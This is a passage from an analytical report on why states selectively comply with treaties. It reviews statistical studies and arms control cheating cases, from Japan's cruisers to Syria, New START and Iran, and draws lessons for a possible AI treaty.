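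Researchers may become able to measure some of the motives behind signing. Vignoli and Onderco (2024) study whether a government's ideology affects its ratification of multilateral treaties. If ideology also affects conduct after ratification, leaving it out would bias estimates of compliance, and researchers can now include it.

### Human rights: bad records and easy entry

Selection may work in the opposite direction with human rights treaties. The IMF checked a member's conduct before encouraging it to sign, while most human rights treaties accept any state that wants to join. *Overcoming Temptations to Violate Human Dignity in Times of Crisis* (Ratner 2004) observes that some governments join mainly to improve their reputation, score propaganda points or gain favour with others. If many repressive governments do this, comparing members with non-members will make the treaty look less effective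 than it is.

The lawyer Louis Henkin claimed that nearly all nations keep nearly all of their international obligations nearly all of the time. Hathaway (2002) tested such claims in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* by comparing 166 countries over almost forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the political representation of women. Countries that had ratified the relevant treaties generally had better ratings than those that had not. But after she controlled for other influences, ratification was often associated with worse ratings than otherwise expected.

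One of her explanations is that ratification lets a government express support for human rights, which relieves the pressure for real change because few others will check what it does next. Poirier and Hoffman offer a similar explanation for the poor results of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with more child labour in their meta-analysis. Repressive governments may want the diplomatic rewards of signing while facing few consequences for failing to comply. In *Twilight of human rights law*, published by openDemocracy, the law professor Eric Posner also finds little evidence that ratification improves a country's performance.

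These averages can hide different results for different rights. Yonatan Lupu's *Best Evidence* (2013) compares obligations within one treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He found that joining the covenant was associated with greater respect for the freedoms of speech, association, assembly and religion, but not with less torture or fewer killings and disappearances. He argues that this is because domestic courts can enforce the covenant only when they have evidence. Banning a newspaper or breaking up a meeting leaves plenty of evidence, while torture usually happens in custody, where the state controls most of the proof.

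The deterrence model predicts this pattern when violations of some obligations are more likely to be detected than violations of others. But these rights also differ in other ways. A government afraid of losing power may value torture more than censorship, or may fail to control its police. Lupu's result therefore supports the idea that states keep obligations when others can see whether they do, but it does not rule out the other explanations.

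People inside a country can enforce a treaty through elections as well as courts. Simmons's 2010 review describes political scientist Xinyuan Dai's theory that even a weak treaty body can improve compliance by informing voters. The theory requires a large group of voters who want compliance and a treaty that gives them new information. The theory also explains why democracies might comply better on average but still break obligations that powerful domestic groups oppose. For instance, an industry that would lose money from an emissions limit could outweigh a larger number of voters who care only a little about the limit.

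Some experimental evidence supports a role for voters in compliance. Michael Tomz told some survey respondents, but not others, that a policy would violate international law, and those he told were much more likely to oppose it. Because he decided who received the information, selection cannot explain the difference. *Preferences and Compliance with International Law* (2021) adds that international norms can shift public opinion even when they are not legally binding. But Simmons cautions that survey opinions do not easily become electoral pressure.

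### The laws of war: compliance by issue

Wars allow a more direct comparison of obligations, because the same two enemies are usually subject to many rules at once. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) uses data on how each side in the interstate wars of the twentieth century treated each opponent, scored separately for issues such as chemical weapons, aerial bombing, prisoners of war and civilians. States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those on the treatment of civilians.

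Morrow found that one side's compliance closely followed the other's, and that this reciprocity was stronger when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Simmons's review summarises the reasoning: precise rules clarify which acts are forbidden and limit how far the other side may go in response, so an army knows what it risks by breaking them. Reciprocity was weaker where individual soldiers could commit violations on their own. A general who finds that enemy troops have shot prisoners cannot tell whether they had orders, while a large gas attack almost certainly required a decision by commanders.

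Ratification was also associated with better conduct by democracies, but not by other states. This may be because domestic politics makes legal promises binding in democracies. Democracies may also be more careful about which promises they make, so the selection problem in the Article VIII dispute affects this finding too.

The comparison between issues has its own weaknesses. Many states had no chemical weapons or did not expect them to be useful, and a state that refrains for those reasons is complying with a shallow obligation. Two enemies may also behave similarly because the war is brutal for both, not because each responds to the other. Still, Morrow's study is among the few with enough detail to show that reciprocity protects some rules better than others. Reciprocity should help most when a violation is easy to attribute to a government and the victim can retaliate in kind.

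### European law: power and capacity

Reciprocity and fear of retaliation play little role in the European Union, where a permanent body, the European Commission, prosecutes violations. The Commission can open an infringement proceeding against a member state, and the case may end before the EU's court. Börzel, Hofmann, Panke and colleagues (2010), in *Obstinate and Inefficient*, used records of these proceedings to separate two explanations that researchers often confuse: a state may violate the law because it is powerful enough to withstand the pressure to comply, or because its administration is too inefficient to comply.

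The findings support parts of both the management and the enforcement schools. Politically powerful members were the most likely to violate European law, and small countries with efficient bureaucracies had the best records. Wealth alone would be a poor measure of power or bureaucratic efficiency, since a large rich state has both the officials to carry out a law and the influence to resist it.

Capacity should matter more for obligations to act than for obligations to refrain. Simmons cites Edith Brown Weiss and Harold Jacobson's comparison of nine countries and five environmental agreements, which found that knowledge, money, authority and access to information were crucial to compliance. She adds that this explanation is less convincing for rules that only require a government to refrain from something. An AI treaty would probably contain both kinds of rule. A state might need a competent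 agency to keep an accurate register of its data centres, but not to cancel its own training run that exceeds the treaty's limit. If the state keeps an accurate register but exceeds the limit on training runs, lack of capacity is not a good explanation for the violation.

Infringement records are an imperfect measure of violations, however. The Commission cannot inspect everything that national officials do, so it relies heavily on complaints from citizens and companies and on reports from governments. It also chooses which cases to pursue. If it hesitates to confront powerful members, the real difference in violations between large and small states may be greater than the records suggest. If small states settle more of their cases before the formal stage, the difference may be smaller.

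### How better monitoring can look like worse compliance

The same difficulty affects most compliance statistics, because researchers can count only detected violations. In the simplest case, the number of recorded violations is the number of actual violations multiplied by the probability of detection. Suppose a country commits 100 violations a year and monitors detect 30 per cent of them. If the country then commits only 80, but better monitoring raises the detection rate to 60 per cent, recorded violations rise from 30 to 48 even though compliance has improved.

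Human rights data may contain this kind of detection bias. Researchers usually take their ratings from annual reports by Amnesty International and the United States government. Over the decades, both have gained access to more information, looked in more places and counted more kinds of conduct as abuse. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time*, built a statistical model that accounts for reporting standards becoming stricter over time. It uses records of events such as mass killings as a steadier point of comparison. By his estimates, respect for human rights has improved since about 1980, whereas the unadjusted ratings show little progress. The adjustment also made states that had ratified the Convention against Torture look better than other states instead of worse.

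If Fariss is right, some of the apparent harm from human rights treaties comes from measuring conduct against a rising standard. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov object that the upward trend depends on how the model treats its records of mass killings. The ratings alone cannot show who is right, because a stricter observer and a more violent government can produce the same score.

Detection bias also weakens the Hoffman study's finding that oversight and transparency are not associated with more effective treaties. These features may uncover violations that would otherwise stay hidden, so the measured record could worsen even as conduct improves. Negotiators may also add oversight where they expect the most cheating. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that monitoring fails, though it is a reason not to assume that monitoring works by itself.

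The bias is even worse for selective compliance, because governments have reason to commit violations where detection is least likely. Suppose that 100 states each have two obligations. Ten states break the first, and monitors catch nine of them. Forty break the second, and monitors catch four. In the record, the first obligation looks like the weaker part of the treaty, although four times as many states broke the second. In the imaginary AI treaty, the statistics might include many refused visits and late declarations but hardly any forbidden training runs.

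More data of the same kind will not correct this error. Researchers can sometimes use a record that does not depend on detection, such as the IMF's data on restrictions. They can also estimate violation and detection as separate stages, but that requires a variable that affects detection without affecting the decision to cheat. Good variables of this kind are scarce because a government that notices closer monitoring will usually take it into account when deciding whether to cheat. Observability is therefore one of the hardest predictors of selective compliance to measure, although it is also one of the most plausible.

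With allowance for selection and detection bias, the evidence on the main factors is as follows:

| Factor | Direction | Strength of evidence | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of the obligation** | Higher cost, less compliance | Strong in theory but weak in statistics, because few studies measure the cost of each obligation | Selection within one treaty |
| **Observability** | Easier to observe, more compliance | Limited: civil rights compared with torture under one covenant, with other possible explanations | Selection within one treaty |
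| **Reciprocity** | More compliance where the other side complies and can respond in kind | Moderate, mainly from the laws of war | Differences between issues, and probably selection within one treaty |
| **Enforcement** | Formal sanctions go with better results outside trade and finance | Moderate to weak, because negotiators choose where to include sanctions | Mostly overall results; selection if sanctions cover only some obligations |
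| **Regime type** | Democracies often comply better after ratifying | Mixed, with a serious selection problem | Mostly overall compliance |
| **Capacity** | More capacity, more compliance | Moderate for European and environmental law, weak for duties to refrain | Overall compliance, and failure at administratively demanding duties |
| **Power** | More power, less compliance | Moderate within the European Union, uncertain elsewhere | Overall compliance |
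| **Domestic groups** | More compliance where organised groups want it and can learn of violations; less where opponents dominate | Moderate, from human rights research and survey experiments | Both, since groups support some obligations and oppose others |

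## Violations hidden behind membership: arms control cases

Case histories show how a state cheated, which compliance statistics rarely do. In each of the five cases in this section, a state stayed in an arms control treaty and kept some of its obligations while secretly breaking others. If governments cheat where they least expect to be caught, these states should have broken the obligations that were hardest to monitor. They mostly did, although Syria and Russia fit this prediction less well than the others.

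### Japanese cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Japan welcomed a pause in battleship building but objected to the 5:5:3 ratio, which allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. As *The Washington Treaty and the Third Republic* explains, the treaty also limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and most other warships to 10,000, but navies could build as many of the smaller ships as they liked. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 then capped the total tonnage of cruisers.

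A cap on total tonnage gives a navy a reason to understate the weight of each ship. If it has 51,000 tons left under the cap, it can build six cruisers of 8,500 tons but only four of 11,000. Japan reported 8,500 tons for each of its four Mogami-class cruisers, built between 1931 and 1937. Wikipedia's *Mogami-class cruiser* puts their actual weight at about 11,000 tons, or 29 per cent more. Japan did obey the ban on starting new battleships, the rule foreigners could check most easily, until the treaties expired at the end of 1936.

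The treaties provided for no inspections, so rivals relied on published figures and on naval attachés, the officers posted to their embassies. British experts doubted the reported weight of the Mogami class because the ships seemed too fast and too heavily armed for it. American intelligence did less well. In the master's thesis *Blinded by the Rising Sun*, Pyke (2016) calls its assessments of the Japanese navy "consistently mediocre" throughout the period and blames Japanese secrecy and "mirror imaging", the habit of assuming that a rival does things as one would oneself. The nine American naval attachés who served in Tokyo also lacked the training to notice subtle changes in technology. They could still learn of larger plans, and according to NavWeaps, one of them reported in 1936 that Japan had designs for warships of 45,000 to 55,000 tons.

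States did not always respond to violations they noticed. British officials once examined the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* and recognised that it exceeded the size limit, but apparently made no formal protest, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. By the mid-1930s, in the view of the naval history site Navy General Board, only Britain, France and the United States felt they had to meet the limits.

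Japan never admitted the excess while the treaties were in force, and its rivals could confirm the true weights only after its defeat in 1945. The weights are now well documented, but Japan's intentions are less clear. Some of the extra tonnage was probably accidental, since warships often turn out heavier than their designers planned, but Japan chose to report the lower figure anyway.

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary that opposes binding AI agreements, uses Japan's withdrawal from the naval treaties as its example of a state that leaves openly and then builds as it likes. Japan did announce its withdrawal in 1934, but it was already cheating secretly by building oversized cruisers. Naval Gazing (2019) accepts that the cheating was extensive but says it is unfair to call the treaties ineffective. That seems right for battleships, which were the main subject of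 the Washington treaty and which Japan stopped building for more than a decade.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but gave nobody the right to inspect. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which draws lessons for AI governance from earlier security agreements, describes the Soviet programme as the most serious known violation. From 1973 to 1991 the Soviet Union ran Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes with more than 50,000 staff. The institutes produced very large quantities of anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile.

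The Soviet Union met the formal duties of membership in the Biological Weapons Convention while running a secret weapons programme. It was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep a treaty's official documents, along with Britain and the United States. From 1987 it also took part in a yearly exchange of reports on laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks, but nobody could check whether the reports were complete. The programme was hard to recognise from outside because laboratories and vaccine plants have obvious civilian uses. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was running a secret programme too.

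Other governments had a warning in April 1979, when an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. American officials suspected an accident at the laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Outsiders had no access to the site, so they could not settle the question.

Much stronger evidence came from people inside the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, sixteen years after Biopreparat began. Alibek left for the United States in 1992. Even after Pasechnik's defection, Soviet officials told visiting British and American experts that the work was defensive. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted the programme in 1992 and acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.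 The programme's existence is therefore beyond serious dispute, though many details depend on the memories of former insiders. It is less clear whether Russia shut all of it down. Perkovich writes in *No Losers*, a paper on the future of arms control, that Russia did not comply fully with the convention.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that the convention failed to detect the programme because it lacked verification and relied on states to report on themselves. That seems right, but the case doesn't show that inspectors would have succeeded. Members later negotiated over a verification system, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that a violator could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". American officials also worried about commercial secrets, so the difficulty of detecting violations may not have been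 their only reason.

The R Street Institute goes further, arguing that the Biological Weapons Convention restrained honest states while the Soviet Union gained an advantage. But the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed. The convention may have given the United States false confidence, but it did not cause its decision to disarm.

### Iraq and the reform of nuclear inspections

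Iraq ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). About twice a year, IAEA inspectors went to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, measured the uranium fuel that Iraq had declared for its research reactors, and found all of it. In buildings there that the inspectors did not visit, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium, which means increasing the share of the isotope that a bomb needs. During the 1980s Iraq also built undeclared plants elsewhere.

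If Iraq had diverted its declared fuel, inspectors would probably have noticed at their next visit, but nobody was measuring the uranium it had not declared. The inspection rules may explain only part of the concealment, because a hidden plant was also safer from another air raid like the one in which Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to build a single bomb using enriched uranium extracted from its declared reactor fuel, which was under inspection. Iraq was apparently willing to risk detection once it expected to have a weapon within months. War interrupted the work in January 1991.

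Western intelligence agencies had suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb but had missed much of the programme. After the war, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear activities and gave inspectors far wider access. Iraq at first denied having anything to declare. Then an Iraqi defector described the enrichment equipment, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries taking it away while guards fired into the air. In July Iraq admitted that it had enriched uranium but claimed its purpose was peaceful. In September the inspectors found documents on weapon design. They learned of the plan to use the reactor fuel only in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The main facts are now documented, and Iraq has admitted them.

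The failure was partly due to how inspections were designed. They were good at checking whether a declaration was correct, but hardly tested whether it was complete. The IAEA could already ask for a "special inspection" at another location, but before 1991 it had never used this power to look for an undeclared site. Its governing board confirmed the power in 1992. When the agency tried to use it in North Korea the next year, the government refused.

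In 1997 the board approved a broader reform, the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing inspection agreement. A state that does so must report much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, certain exports, and nuclear fuel research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can compare these reports with one another and with satellite images and trade records, so a state hiding a plant has to keep its account consistent with more evidence.

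Inspectors also gain access to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. If they are already inspecting a site, they can ask to see another building there with as little as two hours' notice. At Tuwaitha, that would have let them inspect the buildings they had never entered. They may take swabs to detect enrichment, which leaves tiny particles that are difficult to remove.

Under the protocol, inspectors generally need a question about the state's declarations or a specific location to visit, so they can't search the whole country freely. The host may also insist on managed access. The protocol applies only to states that consent to it, and those that most need closer inspection may be especially reluctant to accept it. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's undeclared nuclear work in 2002, and Iran later signed a protocol but never ratified it.

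### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, with inspectors from the other side present. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban had no end date.

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which it later identified as the 9M729. The treaty allowed a state to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft at long range from a fixed launcher on land. Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then fired the same missile over a shorter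 distance from a mobile one. Neither test looked like a violation by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

Coats thought development had probably begun by the mid-2000s, and other reports date the first flight tests to about 2008. The United States did not make a public accusation until about six years after those tests, although officials had suspicions earlier. Inspections might not have shortened the delay, because a missile's range is hard to judge without watching it fly.

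Russia denied the violation and said the missile, the 9M729, had a maximum range of 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's launch canister to journalists and foreign officers. The United States did not attend, because a display on the ground cannot prove how far a missile flies. Russia accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles, which the United States denied. America's NATO allies endorsed its finding against Russia in December 2018, but most of the underlying evidence remained secret. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. In 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired 9M729s at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, which would mean Russia's claim about the range was false.

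Russia could have lawfully withdrawn from the INF Treaty with six months' notice instead of cheating. Perkovich suggests that a state may cheat because the military balance has shifted against it since it signed, and that Russia may have seen the treaty in this way. Several of its neighbours, including China, had missiles that the treaty did not cover. This explains why Russia would want the missile, but not why it would keep it secret. Presumably secrecy kept the United States bound by the treaty for longer. Perkovich adds that cheating may be less risky for governments that face no rival parties, independent organisations or free press at home.

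He also mentions a large radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences, a case that ended very differently. American satellites found the radar in 1983, and Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. By 1989 they had admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. This dispute was easier to resolve because anyone with a satellite could see where the radar stood and which way it faced, and because the Soviet leadership had changed and wanted further agreements.

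### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 to avoid American air strikes, a few weeks after a chemical attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* cites an American estimate that the attack killed more than 1,000 people. Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility and blamed rebels.

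Syria then gave up a large arsenal. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Other countries helped destroy them after their removal in 2014. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the agency that carries out the convention, verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

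But the declaration was incomplete, and inspectors noticed problems from 2014 onwards. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 issues that they had raised, of which they had closed seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemicals and munitions. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the agency had information that more than 100 others might have been involved.

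Syrian forces also kept using chemical weapons. Repeated investigations found that they had used the nerve agent sarin and chlorine-filled bombs, as i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* recounts, though Syria and Russia denied it. In January 2026 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder near a hospital at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 identified people and affecting dozens more. Chlorine has many ordinary uses, so possessing it proves little, and inspectors had to investigate the attacks themselves. Their report on Kafr Zeita came more than nine years after the attack.

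In July 2020 the agency's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues. Syria did neither. In 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights, a penalty they had never used before, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The suspension did not change Syria's conduct. Wasil and colleagues attribute the deadlock partly to the agency's weak enforcement powers and partly to Russia, which protected Syria with its veto in the Security Council.

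After Assad lost power in December 2024, Syria's new government invited inspectors in. Its delegate told the Security Council that they had visited 23 sites by January 2026 (United Nations, *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*). In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta (UN News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). In June the government corrected the declaration it had inherited from Assad, adding the munitions, a production facility and two storage facilities. Syria regained its voting rights on 9 July. Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August, and in early November they found what they believe is more equipment from the programme, according to a Syrian state news agency report (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical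 weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

Much remains unknown even with a cooperative government. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site after the authorities reported them to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation. Danger in the region forced the inspectors to leave for several weeks in the spring of 2026. The present Syrian government admits that its predecessor hid and used weapons, but Russia has not accepted the OPCW's conclusions. At the Security Council in June 2026, Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame and said that the agency had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN News.

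### Comparing the cases

The cases differ in how soon others became suspicious and how long they then waited for proof:

| Case | What the state kept | What it broke | First strong suspicion | Confirmation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Japan, naval treaties** | The ban on new battleships | Weight limits on cruisers | Mid-1930s, from the ships' speed and guns | After defeat in 1945 | Weights documented, intent partly uncertain |
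| **Soviet Union, biological weapons** | Formal membership and yearly reports | The central ban | 1979, from an anthrax outbreak | Defector in 1989, admission in 1992 | Admitted, but full closure disputed |
| **Iraq, nuclear weapons** | Inspections of declared material | Ban on undeclared enrichment and weapons work | 1980s, but without knowledge of the main plants | 1991, with more in 1995 | Admitted and documented |
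| **Russia, INF Treaty** | Destruction of older missiles | Ban on new ones | A few years after tests began in about 2008 | None that Russia accepts | Alleged by the United States and NATO, denied by Russia |
| **Syria, chemical weapons** | Destruction of declared stocks and plants | Full declaration and the ban on use | 2014, from gaps in the declaration | Undeclared munitions found in 2026 | Admitted by the new government, disputed by Russia |

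In Japan, Iraq and Syria, the full facts emerged only after the government had lost a war or fallen. The Soviet programme became known before the Soviet Union collapsed, but the admission came afterwards. Russia is the only accused state in the table whose government has remained in power throughout, and it still denies the violation. Outsiders could often gather enough evidence to suspect a violation, but to remove doubt they usually needed documents, equipment or witnesses that the government controlled.

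### Whether states cheated where inspectors could not look

Iraq is the clearest example of cheating outside the reach of inspectors. For years it left its declared nuclear fuel alone while working on weapons in nearby buildings that inspectors did not have access to. The naval case is similar, except that the gap was in what other countries could observe rather than where inspectors could go. Countries cheated on the weight of their cruisers, which was harder to check than the number of battleships.

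Because the convention allowed no inspections, the Soviet Union had no inspected activity to avoid. We therefore cannot tell from this case whether the programme would have moved, shrunk or stopped if some laboratories had been open to inspectors. The case does show that a huge violation can continue when there are no inspections.

Russia's case fits this pattern only in part. Inspections had ended by the time of the missile tests, but American satellites and other sensors could still observe the test range. If the American account is right, Russia relied on a treaty exception that made each test look lawful. Better access to factories would not have removed that ambiguity, but a ban on testing the same missile from both fixed and mobile launchers might have.

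Syria is the main exception, because inspectors had extensive legal rights there, including challenge inspections. Wasil and colleagues note that these can begin within 12 hours of notice, and that blocking one requires a three-quarters vote of the executive council. In 2013 the council also authorised inspectors to visit other Syrian sites named by a member state. No member requested a challenge inspection. The country was at war, the inspectors depended on the government for safe passage, and nobody had a reliable list of places to search. The chlorine attacks fit the pattern even less. They had victims and witnesses, so Syria could not hide them and instead denied responsibility.

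These cases suggest that detection depended on where inspectors actually went. Iraq and Syria both hid activities in places that inspectors had at least some legal power to visit. Inspectors did not go there because nobody used that power or knew where to apply it.

### Defectors and other insiders

Insiders told inspectors and intelligence agencies where to look or helped them understand what they saw. Pasechnik and Alibek revealed the scale of Biopreparat, and an Iraqi defector explained the enrichment equipment that inspectors then photographed. Hussein Kamel's defection led Iraq to release documents it had withheld for four years. Former weapons experts have also helped in Syria, but only after the government changed. The OPCW has interviewed them several times since March 2025 and is comparing their accounts with samples and captured documents.

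Defection is slow and unpredictable, however. Suppose Biopreparat had an average of 25,000 staff, half the number that Wasil and colleagues give. They would have worked roughly 400,000 person-years before Pasechnik exposed the programme in 1989. Intelligence agencies may have had earlier informants whom they never named, but it would still be unsafe to assume that a large secret project will soon leak. The Soviet Union controlled foreign travel and punished disclosure severely, which must have reduced the number of people able to leave.

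Insiders can also be wrong or dishonest. An Iraqi informant known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. American officials used his story to argue for the 2003 invasion, and he later admitted he had invented it. The most useful informants gave details that others could check against a site, a document or a piece of equipment. Nobody confirmed Curveball's account this way before the war.

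### What is missing from the cases

Case histories make detection look faster than it is because they leave out cheating that nobody found. Iraq's programme lasted about nine years before inspectors exposed it, and the Soviet one lasted sixteen before Pasechnik defected. A programme that began in 1990 and is still hidden would have lasted 36 years, but it would not be counted in the average.

The five cases also leave out states that could have cheated but did not. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, and most have never been seriously accused of violating it. Finding out whether weak monitoring encourages cheating would require knowing how often states complied when nobody was watching. Wasil and colleagues looked for an example of non-compliance under each agreement they studied, which is a sensible way to learn how treaties fail but not how often they fail.

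Known cases also have a less obvious bias. Historians can read the files of governments that lost wars or collapsed, but governments that survived can keep theirs closed, so their violations are probably under-represented. Suspicion is also sometimes mistaken, as when Iraq obstructed inspectors after suspending its weapons programmes, in the period that Coe and Vaynman studied. If the United States had not invaded and searched the country, lists like this one might still include Iraq after 1991 as a case of hidden weapons.

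## Open selection: states that say which obligations they will keep

Some governments announce which obligations they will stop keeping, so the other parties can learn of the breach without a defector or satellite. Because detection is already certain, only a larger penalty will deter the state if it keeps its gains from the breach. Announcing a breach also lets a government offer a legal justification and promise to keep the rest of the treaty. But if it has stopped accepting inspections, the other parties may be unable to check that promise.

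### Russia and New START

The New START treaty took effect in February 2011. It allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two sides exchanged data twice a year, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the host stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The host then opened that missile's nose section so the inspectors could count the warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

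Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States wanted to resume in August 2022, Russia closed its sites. Russia's official explanation, according to *FACTBOX* (2026) from the state news agency TASS, was that flight bans, visa problems and payment difficulties kept its inspectors from travelling, giving the United States a one-sided advantage. The United States denied that anything prevented Russian inspections. On 21 February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. His government said it would still respect the numerical limits and, under a separate agreement, give notice of missile launches.

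Russia argued that American hostility had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which it had signed, and that the United States had exceeded the treaty's limits. Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), also from a Russian state outlet, describes the second complaint. The United States had converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers and no longer counted them. Russia considered the conversions illegitimate, so it still counted them and, with a few other items, put the excess at 101. The United States had declared 800 launchers and bombers, the maximum allowed, so by Russia's count it had 901. The United States replied that it had followed the treaty's conversion rules and that Russia's suspension was legally invalid.

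American satellites could still count silos, submarines and bombers, so they would probably have revealed a large build-up, but they could not show how many warheads each missile carried. Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads in its last declaration, for September 2022, one below the limit. Adding one warhead to each of 100 missiles would have raised the total by more than 6 per cent without changing anything a satellite can count. In January 2025 the State Department told Congress that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly for part of the year. The United States could not tell whether Russia was keeping its promise. But a small excess would hardly have changed the military balance, and the United States was still likely to notice a large one.

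The United States responded mostly in kind. By June 2023 it had stopped sending Russia its detailed data, most notifications and the flight data from missile tests, and it had revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It called these steps lawful countermeasures, which an injured state can reverse once the other side complies again. Russia did not resume inspections. It probably lost less information from the countermeasures than the United States lost from Russia's suspension, because American budgets and congressional hearings reveal a good deal about American forces.

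New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year, but Donald Trump called it "badly negotiated" and said it was "being grossly violated", according to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After those six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

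Since the treaty expired, neither state has had a legal limit on its strategic weapons, so adding warheads is no longer a breach. The treaty's ban on interfering with the other side's satellites has also lapsed.

### Iran's retreat from inspections

Iran had accepted three sets of nuclear rules. The first is its legally binding safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1974. The second is the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and which Iran applied only provisionally. The third was the 2015 nuclear deal, a political agreement that capped enrichment and added closer monitoring.

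The United States left the deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to abandon its own commitments step by step, citing a passage that let it stop performing them "in whole or in part" if sanctions returned. Britain, France and Germany did not accept this as a justification and began the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020. Each later step, including two that followed military attacks, took more away from what inspectors could know:

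| Date | What changed | What inspectors could no longer establish |
|---|---|---|
| **May 2019** | Iran announced that it would stop observing some of the deal's limits, and exceeded them from July, but left monitoring in place | Very little, since they could measure the excess |
| **February 2021** | Iran ended the deal's extra monitoring and stopped applying the Additional Protocol | How many centrifuges Iran was making, whether it had undeclared sites, and its exact uranium stock on a given day |
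| **June 2022** | Iran removed the cameras and other equipment installed under the deal | A continuous record of centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate |
| **June 2025** | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites; inspectors left, and Iran suspended cooperation by law | The size and location of the enriched uranium stock |
| **February 2026** | Israel and the United States attacked again | The condition of every declared facility except the Bushehr power plant |

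After 2021, inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants under the safeguards agreement. IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) could therefore report that one plant, Fordow, was producing more than 34 kilograms a month of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Weapons usually need about 90 per cent. But inspectors could no longer watch the workshops that made the centrifuges, so they could not rule out that Iran had spare machines for an undeclared plant. The agency said it would be impossible to restore the record of centrifuge production. Even with renewed access, inspectors would have no reliable earlier count to compare with what they found.

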